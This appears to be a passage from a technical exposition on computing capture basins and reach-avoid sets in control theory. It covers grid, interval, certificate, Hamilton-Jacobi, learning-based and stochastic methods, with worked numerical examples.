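The tangency theorem can confirm a candidate but does not supply one. To compute a set from scratch, one can go back to discrete steps. Saint-Pierre published a method for viability kernels in 1994, and Kittel and colleagues describe how it works. Cover K with a grid fine enough that no state is further than h from a grid point, and choose a short time step Δt and a finite list of controls. For each grid point x and control u, follow the velocity in a straight line to x + f(x,u)Δt. Then count as successors all grid points within a distance of

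h + (M·l/2)·Δt²

from there. The h is needed because the landing point usually falls between grid points. The other term allows for the error of treating the velocity as constant during the step, where M is the greatest speed and l limits how quickly the velocity changes from one state to another. The result is a finite graph, on which shrinking must stop. Saint-Pierre proved that the outcome converges to the true kernel when h and Δt go to zero in a suitable way.

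To build the capture basin of a target C, one starts from the grid points in C and grows the set instead of shrinking it. Kittel and colleagues describe this step for the case where the whole state space is allowed. With a constraint set K, one also discards grid points outside K in every round.

They call the resulting set an approximation from the interior, but the generous definition of a successor can make it too large. In the main numerical example, x' = x − x³ + u, M is 2.075 and l is 5.75. With about 20,000 grid points spaced 0.0001 apart and a time step of 0.01, the successors are all grid points within about 0.00065 of the landing point. From −0.25, the system falls by 0.00034 in one step even under the strongest upward push. But the successors include a point 0.0003 above the start, so the system can climb on the grid. As a result, the computed basin extends down to about −0.275,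 although the true edge is at −0.209. Halving the time step and quartering the spacing brings the computed edge to about −0.241. The spacing has to shrink faster than the time step. Otherwise, the h in the formula would allow a false climb of the same speed however fine the grid.

Rounding to the nearest grid point can cause the opposite error. With a spacing and a time step of 0.01, a full upward push from 0.89 moves the system by 0.0039, which rounds back to 0.89. The computed basin then never grows below 0.9, although the real system gets from 0.89 to the target in less than 0.03 units of time. So grid methods give guarantees only in the limit, as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that, for discrete-time systems, a kernel computed at a fixed resolution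 need not contain the true one or be contained in it, and may include unsafe states. Its method instead computes a value for each state, and the resulting reach-avoid set is never too large at any resolution.

Kittel and colleagues applied the grid to a model with three variables: atmospheric carbon, world economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Carbon must stay within 345 billion tonnes above the pre-industrial level, and output must be at least 40 trillion dollars a year. Society can cut the basic rate of economic growth from 3% to 1.5%, and it can use taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuel.

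Output and knowledge can grow without limit, so an ordinary grid cannot cover them. Kittel and colleagues replaced each quantity x by x/(x_mid + x), which lies between 0 and 1, and set x_mid to their estimate of the present value to put the present in the middle. They also divided every velocity by its own size (plus a tiny constant) so that each time step covers a similar distance. This changes the system's speed along each path but not the path itself, so it does not change a capture basin that has no deadline.

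From some states, society can reach a region where renewables are so cheap that the economy stays within the limits by itself. From others, it can stay within the limits forever by switching between the two growth rates to restrain growth, but it cannot reach that region because the permitted taxes and subsidies are too weak to make renewables competitive. These states are like c in the six-state system.

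### Boxes that bracket the basin

An approximation that can err in either direction does not guarantee that a particular state is in the basin. Mehdi Lhommeau, Luc Jaulin and Laurent Hardouin instead compute two sets, one certain to lie inside the basin and one certain to contain it. They introduced the approach in *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis* (2007), where they tested it on Zermelo's problem of steering a vessel through a current, and improved it in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis* (2011).

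Interval arithmetic works with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7 and y − x between 1 and 4. A computer can apply the same rules to a differential equation, starting from a whole box of states, and obtain a larger box that is guaranteed to contain every resulting evolution. Rounding errors make this box slightly larger, but it still contains every evolution.

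The main example can be worked by hand for starting states from 0.89 to 0.9, with u = 0.2. While x is between 0.89 and 1, x³ is between 0.704 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the velocity x − x³ + 0.2 between 0.09 and 0.496. (The true range is narrower, from 0.2 to 0.386, because interval arithmetic treats x and x³ as independent.) After 0.15 units of time, the system is somewhere between 0.903 and 0.975. This range lies within the target, and the system stays in K on the way, which proves that every state in the starting interval belongs to the capture basin.

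The algorithm covers K with boxes and keeps an inner set, which starts empty, and an outer set, which starts as all the boxes. It applies four tests to each box:

- If the box lies inside the target, it joins the inner set.
- If the box lies entirely outside K, it leaves the outer set.
- If some control takes the whole box into the inner set without leaving K, it joins the inner set.
- If, for every control, the system ends up outside the outer set after some fixed time and misses the target on the way, the box leaves the outer set.

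Smaller boxes settle more cases, and in the 2011 version the size of the boxes varies across the state space. The true basin lies between the two sets at every stage, so one can stop at any time. A coarse first pass can quickly discard large parts of the state space.

The inner set grows and the outer set shrinks, much as in the two sequences above. For the same reason, the outer set can never become smaller than Viab(K,C). The last test never removes a box containing a state like c, because from c the system can stay inside the outer set forever. So if there are states where the system can wait forever but cannot reach the target, a gap remains between the two sets however small the boxes are.

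The 2011 test case is a car on a hilly track with an engine too weak to climb the steepest slope. The state is the car's position s along the track and its velocity w:

s' = w

w' = −9.81·sin(g(s)) − 0.7·w + u

Here g(s) = (1.1·sin(1.2s) − 1.2·sin(1.1s))/2 is the angle of the slope, 0.7·w is friction, and the engine's push u lies between −2 and 2. The car must keep s between 0 and 12 and w between −6 and 6. The target is a dip, with s between 3.5 and 4.5 and w between −1 and 1. A second dip lies near s = 9.5. On the slope between the two, gravity pulls the car back with a strength of up to about 4.3, more than twice the engine's maximum push. A car at rest in the second dip therefore has to reverse up the far slope first to gain speed.

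Lhommeau and colleagues computed the inner and outer sets for this problem and show them in a figure, but they don't report running times or the number of boxes. The example shows that the tests work on a system where the engine and gravity oppose each other, but it has only two state variables. Computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes or grid points and six give a trillion.

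### Certificates

Computing the whole basin is often unnecessary. An engineer may only want to know that a system will succeed from its usual starting states, and a single function can be enough to show this.

Let K be closed and bounded, and choose a reasonably smooth policy u(x). Suppose there is a differentiable function V and a number ε > 0 such that

1. V(x) > 0 at every state on the boundary of K that is not in C, and
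2. at every state in K outside C where V(x) ≤ 0, the policy makes V fall at a rate of at least ε, that is, ∇V(x)·f(x,u(x)) ≤ −ε.

Then every state in K with V(x) ≤ 0 belongs to the capture basin. If the system starts at such a state x₀, V keeps falling until the system reaches C, so V stays at or below zero. The system therefore can't leave K before reaching C, since it would first have to reach a boundary state where V is positive. V also has a lowest value m, because it is continuous on a closed, bounded set, so the system must reach C within (V(x₀) − m)/ε units of time. Control engineers call V a *reach-avoid certificate*. They can check one using only the velocities at each state, without solving the differential equation.

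In the main example, take V(x) = −0.1 − x and the constant push u = 0.2. For the states below the target, restrict K to the interval from −0.5 to 1.1. Any journey that stays in this smaller interval also stays in the original one. The first condition holds because V is 0.4 at −0.5 and the upper end, 1.1, is in the target. V is at most zero when x ≥ −0.1, and between there and the target it falls at a rate of at least 0.101, so every state from −0.1 upwards is in the basin. The system has to travel a distance of at most 1.0, so it reaches the target within 9.9 units of time, although the true worst case is 2.8.

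In a discrete system, the round in which a state joins the growing sequence serves the same purpose. In the six-state example, g joins in round 1, b in round 2 and a in round 3, so the policy a→b→g lowers the round number at every step. State c can't have such a number, because the number would have to decrease on the move c→c, which returns to the same state.

V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε per unit of time, and a smaller ε gives a longer guaranteed arrival time. For the states from −0.2 upwards, V(x) = −0.2 − x is also a certificate, but it falls at a rate of only 0.008 at the start, so the guaranteed arrival time is 137.5 when the true one is 5.5. At −0.209 the velocity is zero, so no positive ε works.

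The condition on V needs only a small change to account for disturbances, which is that V must fall at the required rate whatever the disturbance does. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, V(x) = −0.1 − x still barely meets this condition. In the worst case, it falls at a rate of 0.001 at x = −0.1, because the edge of the guaranteed basin is nearby, at about −0.101.

A suitable V is harder to guess when there are more variables. For the car on the hill, mechanical energy alone does not meet the second condition. With the engine off, friction reduces the energy at a rate of 0.7·w², which is zero whenever the car is momentarily at rest partway up a slope. Adding a small multiple of (s − 3.9)·w to the energy, where 3.9 is roughly the bottom of the target dip, makes V strictly decrease everywhere in a region around the dip except at the bottom, which is in the target.

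A computer can also search for V, written as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Suppose the policy is fixed, and V is required to be at most zero on a chosen set of starting states and to fall throughout K outside C. Then the average of two certificates is also a certificate, so the search is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global. However, K must be small enough to exclude any state outside C where the policy holds the system still, such as −0.209 in the main example, because V cannot fall there.

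If the search finds a certificate, this proves that those starting states are in the capture basin. If it finds none, they may still be in the basin, since a polynomial of higher degree or a different policy might work.

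## Reach-avoid value functions and probabilities

A certificate proves that some states are in the capture basin but may leave others undecided. The *reach-avoid value* is a function whose sign shows whether each state is in the basin and whose magnitude measures how narrowly the best attempt succeeds or fails.

To build it, choose a function l that is at most zero exactly on the target C and a function g that is at most zero exactly on the constraint set K. Signed distance always works. It is the distance to the set for points outside and minus the distance to the edge for points inside. In the main numerical example, x' = x − x³ + u with u between −0.2 and 0.2, K runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and C from 0.9 to 1.1, so the signed distances are l(x) = |x − 1| − 0.1 and g(x) = |x − 0.5| − 1.

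### Scoring a journey

Fisac and colleagues give an evolution x(·) the payoff

min over τ of max{ l(x(τ)), max over s ≤ τ of g(x(s)) }

Here τ is a candidate arrival time. The first entry is the distance from the target at τ, and the second is the worst value of g up to then. The larger of the two is at most zero only if the system is in C at τ and has stayed in K until then. The outer minimum gives the value for the best arrival time.

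Suppose the system starts at 0 and the controller holds u = 0.2. It passes through 1, where l is −0.1, and g stays at or below −0.5 on the way. The payoff is −0.1, a success. Now suppose it starts at 1.8, outside K, where g is 0.3. It soon enters the target, but the largest value of g up to any later time is still 0.3, so the payoff is 0.3, a failure despite reaching the target.

The reach-avoid value V of a state is the lowest payoff that any control can achieve from there. With a deadline of 2, the value at 0 is about 0.03, because the best attempt ends about 0.03 short of the target. Without a deadline, a state can have value zero whether or not the system can reach the target from it. For example, if the target were the single point 1 and there were no control, a system starting at 0.1 would get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and its payoff would still be zero.

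The payoff does not depend on what happens after arrival. Fisac and colleagues mention an alternative that combines the lowest l with the worst g over the whole period up to the deadline, so the system must also stay in K after it arrives. The two payoffs differ when K runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and C from 0.5 to 0.6, where every evolution passes through the target and then leaves K. This is a success under the first payoff, but a failure under the alternative if the deadline is late enough for the system to leave.

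### Why the model lets the system run into the obstacle

The smallest l reached by any evolution that stays in K can jump between neighbouring states, which is a drawback of this seemingly simpler definition.

For example, a raft that nobody can steer drifts down a river. A sandbank covers the right half of the river from 100 to 140 metres downstream, the target is everything beyond 200 metres, and the raft has time to drift 210 metres. If it starts one centimetre to the left of the sandbank's edge, it gets 10 metres into the target, so the smallest l is −10. If it starts one centimetre to the right, it runs aground 100 metres short, so the smallest l is 100. Numerical methods estimate slopes by comparing neighbouring grid points, and a jump of 110 metres between them ruins the estimate.

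The min-max payoff avoids the jump by allowing the imaginary raft to drift on through the sand and measuring how far in it goes. A start one centimetre to the right now scores 0.01, and one centimetre to the left scores −0.01. The value changes gradually and crosses zero at the edge of the capture basin. However, it no longer measures how close the raft can get to the target.

Fisac and colleagues credit this approach to Olivier Bokanowski, Nicolas Forcadel and Hasnaa Zidani, who published it in 2010. It works even if the controller cannot steer away from the edge of K at some points. Bouhmady and colleagues rely on this for their manufacturer, whose price and advertising may not be enough to turn production around in time.

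### Equations for the value

Let V(x,t) be the value of state x at time t when the deadline is T. Ignoring the constraint for a moment, V stays constant along the best path, because the best score from here is the best score from the next state on that path. In symbols:

∂V/∂t + min over u of ∇V·f(x,u) = 0

The first term is the change in V as the deadline approaches, and the second is the change due to the system's movement under the best control. In the main example, the second term is V_x·(x − x³) − 0.2·|V_x|, where V_x is the slope of V. The controller pushes at full strength in whichever direction lowers V, so below the target u = 0.2, as before.

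Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, add the constraint. If the system has to be in the target exactly at time T, the equation becomes

max{ g − V, ∂V/∂t + min over u of ∇V·f } = 0, with V(x,T) = max{l, g}

Mathematicians call this a *variational inequality*. For the maximum to be zero, both entries must be at most zero and at least one must equal zero. The first entry requires V to be at least g, since a violation happening now cannot be undone. Where V is greater than g, the second entry must be zero, so V stays constant along the best path, as before. Where V equals g, V may fall along the best path, as it does when the worst moment on the path is its start.

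To allow arrival at any time up to T, Margellos and Lygeros give the controller an imaginary dial between 0 and 1 that scales every velocity. At 0 the system freezes. A system that reaches the target early can freeze there and still be in it at T. The dial adds no new states to the path, because it only slows the journey. It changes one term of the equation:

max{ g − V, ∂V/∂t + min{ 0, min over u of ∇V·f } } = 0

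If some control lowers V, the dial should be at full speed. If every control would raise V, freezing is better, and the rate of change is 0.

The dial is harmless only if everything else stands still. If the target moves, a frozen system can wait for it to arrive, which an aircraft cannot do in mid-air. An older remedy is to make time a state variable, like the clock for deadlines in an earlier section, but this makes the grid much larger. Fisac and colleagues instead remove the dial and use l directly:

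max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + min over u of ∇V·f, l − V }, g − V } = 0

The end condition is the same, and l, g and f may all depend on time. The new entry makes l an upper bound on V, because the system can always treat the present as its arrival time. The exception is where g exceeds l, and there V equals g. Everywhere else V lies between g and l, and it is constant along the best path wherever it equals neither.

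All three cases occur in the main example with two units of time left. At x = 1 the system starts in the middle of the target, so V equals the ceiling, −0.1. At x = 1.5 it can easily reach the target, but it starts on the edge of K, so V equals the floor, 0. At x = 0 the floor is −0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9. Here V is about 0.03, which comes from the state the system reaches at the deadline.

In discrete time the equation reduces to

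V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), lowest V one step later } }

This is the operator F from the previous section, written with numbers instead of sets. The minimum corresponds to "in the target or one step from success" and the maximum to "and in K". The computer works backwards from the deadline. At each time step it updates V on the grid using the slopes, takes the minimum with l, and then takes the maximum with g.

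Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle with speed 0.5 that must reach a target moving down at speed 1.5 and avoid a square obstacle moving down at speed 1. They used geometry to find the exact basin, which excludes a small triangle just below the obstacle because a vehicle there cannot get out of the way in time. On grids from 51 × 51 to 301 × 301 points, the average error of the computed boundary was about a tenth of the grid spacing, and the largest error was about half the spacing.

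Their second test compared the method with the older approach of treating time as a state variable. An attacker moving in a plane must reach a rising target before a growing obstacle blocks the way, while a defender moving along a vertical line tries to intercept. The game has three state variables, or four with time. The older method took about 1 hour and 50 minutes on a laptop, on a grid with 45 points per variable. The new one took about 3 minutes with 51 points per variable, and the two boundaries agreed to within one grid cell. The paper calls this two orders of magnitude faster, but the reported times give a factor of about 37, which is close to the ratio of grid sizes (4.1 million points to 133,000).

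Margellos and Lygeros applied their equations to two airliners with crossing flight plans. Each must pass through a "target window", a region of space that it has to enter during a set period, and stay out of a cylinder centred on the other, 5 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet high. The pilots can vary their speed by 10% around its normal value, and the wind can blow at up to 12 metres per second in each direction. The any-time equation gives the states when the window opens from which an aircraft can enter it before it closes. The terminal-time equation gives the earlier states from which the aircraft can be in that set when the window opens. The resulting basin excludes the zone where the two might come too close, and some states outside it from which an aircraft would end up there.

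Because targets may move, the method also handles several targets in order. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from the last task and compute its value, V₂. For the task before it, they replace l by max{l, V₂}, so that arriving counts only if the last task is still possible from there. For example, a driver collecting a parcel on the way to a fuel station must reach the parcel with enough fuel left to get to the station. They prove that the resulting set of starting states is exact.

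### Some control, every disturbance

When a disturbance d also acts, the set depends on the order of "some control" and "every disturbance". Suppose x' = u + d, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the system starts at 0 and must be within 0.1 of 0 after one unit of time. If the controller has to fix a plan in advance, no plan works, because steady disturbances of 1 and −1 lead to final states two units apart. A controller that can respond to d sets u = −d and keeps the system at 0. Most theories therefore let one side respond to the other's input up to the present moment but not to its future. The set can also depend on which side responds. Suppose x' = u·d, where each input is either −1 or 1, and the system must get from 1 to 0. If the controller sees d first, it picks u = −d and the system arrives after one unit of time. If the disturbance can respond to u, it picks d = u and drives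 the system away forever. In the equations, the minimum over u becomes "max over d of min over u" if the controller has the advantage, and "min over u of max over d" if the disturbance has it. Margellos and Lygeros give the advantage to the controller, whereas Chen and colleagues give it to the disturbance.

### Learning the value

Grid methods work for up to about five continuous state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). Beyond that, one can try to learn V from experience. A reinforcement learner tries an action, observes the next state, and moves its estimate for the first state towards the value the equation gives. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so reaching a target safely has to be translated into a reward for arriving and a penalty for failing. The min-max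 payoff has no penalty to tune. In a simple navigation task, Hsu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning worked well only with the right penalty. With two thin obstacles in the way, its learned policy still ran into them from some starting points, even when every collision ended the training episode.

However, the discrete equation for V can have more than one solution. State c in the six-state system can only stay where it is or move to a forbidden state. Let l be −1 in the target and 1 elsewhere, and let g be −1 in K and 1 elsewhere. At c, the equation reads

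V(c) = max{ −1, min{ 1, V(c) } }

Every number from −1 to 1 satisfies this. The true value is 1, since c never reaches the target, but a learner's initial guess of −1 would go uncorrected.

Hsu and colleagues fix this with a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

V(x) = γ·max{ g(x), min{ l(x), lowest V one step later } } + (1 − γ)·max{ l(x), g(x) }

One can read this as a journey that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ and is then scored by its current state. At c the equation becomes V(c) = γ·V(c) + (1 − γ), whose only solution is 1. More generally, taking maxima and minima never increases the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so each round of updates multiplies the gap by at most γ. This makes the update a *contraction*, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. Hsu and colleagues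 prove that, on a finite grid of states and actions, a learner that keeps trying every action in every state converges to this solution with probability 1.

Discounting makes the set too small. In the six-state system, b is one step from the target and has the discounted value 1 − 2γ, while a is two steps away and has the value 1 − 2γ². With γ = 0.6, b counts as a success but a does not. Including a requires γ above about 0.71. In general, a state n steps from the target has the value 1 − 2γⁿ, so including a state 100 steps away requires γ of at least 0.9931, and 1,000 steps requires 0.9993. At such values, the gap between guesses shrinks by less than 1% per round. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set never contains a state outside the true basin and, under mild conditions, grows to fill it as γ approaches 1.

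These guarantees apply when the values are calculated exactly, with a separate number for every state and action. For larger problems, Hsu and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the values, which guarantees neither convergence nor safety. They measured how often the network predicted success from states where its own policy failed. For a simulated car with a limited turning rate, which has three state variables, this false-success rate was 6.6% in one version and 7.9% in another. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a game between two cars, each with six state variables.

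To fix this, they use the network only to propose policies. They simulate the learned policy from each state and count the state only if the policy succeeds in simulation. With an accurate simulator, the false-success rate is zero by construction. In the two versions of the car problem, this check wrongly rejected 4.8% and 2.5% of states.

Simulation is less reassuring when there is an opponent, because the simulated opponent may play badly. In the game between two cars, Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and replaced the defender's choices with about 59,000 fixed sequences of manoeuvres. In 33% of the cases, at least one sequence stopped the attacker from winning. In some of these, the learned defender had chased the attacker when it should have blocked the way to the target.

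### Larger networks in 2026

A γ close to 1 gives an accurate set but makes training slow and unstable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) looks for a discounted update that preserves the meaning of the set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction with no discount at all. They consider only the problem of avoiding a failure region, with no target to reach. If m(x) is the signed distance from that region, positive outside it, their update is

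V(x,t) = min{ m(x), (1 − β)·V(x, t + Δ) + β·max over u of V(x + f(x,u)·δ, t) }

Here Δ is a step in time, δ is a step along the velocity, and β = Δ/(Δ + δ). The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, so the values at t + Δ are already known. The unknown values at time t enter only with the weight β, which is less than 1, so the update is a contraction. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the true, undiscounted value as both steps shrink to zero. However, making δ small relative to Δ pushes β towards 1, which loosens the bound they use for the effect of network errors. That bound contains the factor 1/(1 − β)², which is 4 when β is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9.

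They tested the method on a drone moving vertically, a quadrotor with 13 state variables and an artificial system with 40. They report results competitive with those of networks trained to satisfy the differential equation directly. They also examined the boundary of the set for the drone and the 40-variable system, and their method recovered that boundary more accurately. They point out that comparing volumes can miss errors there. Two sets can have nearly the same volume and still differ in the states where accurate information about safety matters most for control.

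Another way to judge a learned set is to simulate from states inside it and count the collisions. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) does this for a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spheres between a floor and a ceiling, again with no target. The three settings were sparse obstacles, dense obstacles, and a room nine times as large. With the new method, 0.004% to 0.16% of simulated flights collided, depending on the setting. With DeepReach, the best-known alternative, which trains a network on the differential equation, 0.10% to 13.2% collided even when it was trained separately for each scene.

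A method can achieve a low collision rate by labeling very few states as safe. The same tests therefore include a trivial method that labels a state as safe only if the quadrotor cannot reach an obstacle from it, and so never collides. They also measure how much of a reference safe set each method recovers. The new method recovered 99.5% with sparse obstacles and 96.4% in the large room, but only 79% with dense obstacles, where clusters of spheres were often larger than any in training.

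*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) handles reach-avoid problems as well as pure avoidance. It trains a network backwards from the deadline, one time window at a time, using the result for each window as the end condition for the next. This keeps the network tied to the known values at the deadline and avoids estimating the slopes of V. The paper reports accurate values on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. It also applies the method to small racing cars whose controller receives more than 16,000 numbers from the car's own viewpoint. These problems are far too large for a grid, but a network's accuracy on test problems does not prove that a particular state is safe.

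### When the disturbance is random

So far the disturbance has been an opponent. When the disturbance is random, as wind is, a controller that prepares for the worst sequence of gusts may rule out states from which it would almost always succeed. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, there is no worst case to prepare for. It is then natural to assign each state the probability of reaching C before leaving K.

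Sean Summers and John Lygeros gave a recursion for the best achievable probability within a fixed number of steps. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, state it in full. Let p_n(x) be the best probability with n steps left. Then

- p_n(x) = 1 if x is in C,
- p_n(x) = 0 if x is outside K,
- p_n(x) = max over u of the expected value of p_{n−1} at the next state otherwise.

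With no steps left, p_0 is 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else. The recursion has the same structure as V's, except that it averages over the disturbance instead of taking the worst case.

Suppose a robot has to insert a fragile part and can choose between two actions at each step. The quick one succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the part, which violates the constraints. The slow one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing.

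| Steps left | Quick action now | Slow action now, then the best choice | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 | 0.975 |

The best policy is to work slowly until the last step and then hurry, so the right action depends on the time left as well as the state. Each extra step halves the probability of failure, and with ten steps the highest probability of success is about 0.9998. With no deadline, the slow action alone succeeds with probability 1.

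The recursion treats breaking the part and running out of time as equally bad. With three steps, the best policy breaks the part with probability 0.025. Using only the slow action never breaks the part and succeeds with probability 0.875, which is enough if the required success probability is 0.8.

The answer is very different if an opponent chooses the outcome of each action. Every slow attempt would then fail and every quick one would break the part, so the robot's starting state would be outside the guaranteed basin whatever the deadline. If the robot could choose the outcome as well as the action, the state would be in the capture basin with one step left. Both results would be the same for a robot whose quick action works one time in a hundred.

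A target also makes probabilities over long periods more informative. A system with a 1% risk of violating a constraint at each step has about a 37% chance of avoiding a violation for 100 steps, and that chance falls toward zero if the system never finishes. If it finishes after ten steps, it has about a 90% chance of never violating a constraint. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* to argue against learning the probability of failure alone.

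Their method learns the probability of success for a fixed policy. A network is trained on pairs of consecutive states from simulated runs. The label for the first state is 0 if it violates the constraints, 1 if it is in the target, and otherwise the network's current estimate for the second state. The method requires neither a formula for the dynamics nor the distribution of the disturbances, so it suits legged robots, whose feet make and break contact with the ground. It needs no discount if every run eventually ends in the target or in a violation. If the policy might wait forever, the problem of state c returns, because any probability satisfies the equation at a state that always leads to itself.

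Fontanari and colleagues compared their sets with ones computed against an opponent, on systems as complex as a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They report that their sets were larger and more accurate when the disturbances were random. However, the probabilities apply only to the policy that generated the data, so a low probability may mean that no policy would do well from that state or only that this policy is poor.

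### Certificates for probabilities

A learned probability is an estimate, and the exact recursion needs a grid whose size, as before, grows exponentially with the state dimension. To get a guarantee, one can again look for a single function that satisfies a few inequalities.

A function W gives an upper bound on the probability of success if it is at least 0 everywhere, at least 1 on the target, and, at every state x in K outside C, its expected value at the next state is at most W(x) for every action. Under any policy, the value of W along the journey is then a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, so its expected value when the journey ends is at most its starting value. Since W is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the journey ends in the target, the probability of success from x is at most W(x). If the robot had only the quick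 action, W = 0.9 at the start and 0 after a breakage would satisfy the conditions. With the slow action as well, W at the start must be at least 0.5 + 0.5·W, so it must be at least 1. This bound is exact because, without a deadline, the slow action eventually succeeds.

Kariotoglou and colleagues use a similar inequality for problems with a deadline. The best probability with n steps left is the smallest function that, for every state and action, is at least the expected value of p_{n−1} at the next state. Finding this function is a linear program. With two steps left, the robot's program finds the smallest number that is at least 0.9 and at least 0.95. For continuous states, they restrict the search to weighted sums of a limited number of bell-shaped functions, which gives an upper bound on the probability. They also enforce the inequality only at randomly sampled states and actions, so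 the bound holds only with a stated level of confidence. An upper bound can show that a state is too risky, but not that it is safe enough.

A lower bound needs inequalities in the opposite direction, along with protection against waiting forever. Fix a policy and a number γ below 1, and find a bounded function v that is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside K. At every state in K outside C, require

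v(x) ≤ γ · (expected value of v at the next state)

Then the policy succeeds from x with probability at least v(x). For every n, v(x) is at most the probability of reaching the target within n steps plus γⁿ times the largest value of v, and the second term goes to zero as n grows. Without γ, one could set v(c) = 1 at a state c outside the target that the system never leaves, and the inequality would wrongly imply certain success from c.

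For the robot that always works slowly, the condition is v ≤ γ·(0.5 + 0.5v). This proves a success probability of at least 0.818 with γ = 0.9 and at least 0.980 with γ = 0.99, while the true probability is 1. As in reinforcement learning, the factor γ makes the estimate conservative, and moving it towards 1 removes most of the gap.

*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) gives conditions for both lower and upper bounds with a deadline, and tests them on two examples, using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to search for the functions. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) compares several such conditions for problems without a deadline. Most conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so a state can meet the required probability even when no function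 satisfies them. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) gives conditions that are also necessary.

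## How capture basins differ from basins of attraction

For a system with fixed dynamics and no constraints, the basin of attraction of an equilibrium equals the capture basin of a small target around it. The two sets differ, for different reasons, when the system has controls, when its path is constrained, or when it can pass through the target.

### Where they coincide

Let x* be an equilibrium of x' = f(x) and B its basin of attraction. Let N be a neighbourhood of x*, meaning that N contains every state within some distance of x*, however small. If N lies inside B, and X is the whole state space, then

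B = Capt(X,N)

This holds because an evolution from a state in B converges to x*, so it enters N in finite time, which puts the state in the capture basin. Conversely, if an evolution reaches N, it is then in B and converges to x* from there, so its starting state also belongs to B. The same argument works when the attractor is a loop, such as the gait of a walking machine.

In the equation x' = x − x³, the targets [0.9, 1.1] and [0.5, 3] both have the capture basin (0, ∞), which is also the basin of attraction of +1. The two basins are equal because each target is a neighbourhood of 1 contained in the basin of attraction, and both conditions are needed. The target [−0.1, 1.1] extends outside the basin of attraction, so its capture basin includes the states from −0.1 to 0, which never converge to 1. The single point 1 is not a neighbourhood, and its capture basin is only that point because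 no evolution starting elsewhere reaches it in finite time.

With a constraint set K, the system must also never leave the target N once it has entered. If this holds and N lies inside both K and B, then Capt(K,N) is exactly the set of states from which the system stays in K forever and converges to x*. The proof is the same, with the added step that an evolution stays in K after reaching N because it stays in N.

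Without that extra property, the result can fail. Suppose p and q spiral towards zero according to p' = −0.1p − q and q' = p − 0.1q. Let K be the rectangle where |p| ≤ 1 and |q| ≤ 0.5, and let N be the thinner rectangle inside it where |p| ≤ 0.9 and |q| ≤ 0.1. The state p = 0.9, q = 0 is in N, so it belongs to the capture basin. A quarter of a turn later, q is about 0.77, so the system has left K.

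Grüne and Zidani (2015), in *Zubov's equation for state-constrained perturbed nonlinear systems*, prove a version for systems with disturbances. Every evolution must now succeed, so the counterpart of the capture basin is an absorption basin. They also require a single time limit by which every evolution from the state has reached a small ball around the equilibrium, and a single positive distance that every evolution keeps from the forbidden region. These extra requirements remove only states on the boundary of the set.

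### Where they come apart

The main numerical example adds a control u between −0.2 and 0.2 to the same equation. With K from −0.5 to 1.5 and C from 0.9 to 1.1, the capture basin is (−0.209, 1.5]. The basin of attraction of +1 with the control switched off is (0, ∞), so it lacks the states in (−0.209, 0] but includes those above 1.5, which the capture basin excludes.

| Starting states | Basin of +1 with u = 0 | Capture basin |
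|---|---|---|
| −0.209 < x ≤ 0 | no: the system stays at 0 or falls to −1 | yes: a full upward push reaches C |
| 0 < x ≤ 1.5 | yes | yes |
| x > 1.5 | yes | no: the system starts outside K |

The states up to 0 are in the capture basin because someone can choose the evolution. When each state has only one possible evolution, "some evolution succeeds" and "every evolution succeeds" are equivalent.

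Suppose a policy, which fixes the choice of control, gives the system an attractor, and C contains a neighbourhood of that attractor. The policy's constrained basin is the set of states from which it keeps the system in K forever and brings it to the attractor. This set is contained in the capture basin Capt(K,C), because the policy produces one of the available evolutions, and that evolution enters C in finite time without leaving K. With u = 0, the constrained basin is (0, 1.5], which misses some of the capture basin. With u = 0.2 throughout, the system settles at 1.088, inside C, and the constrained basin is the whole of (−0.209, 1.5]. With u = −0.2, it settles at 0.879, outside C, so the result does not apply.

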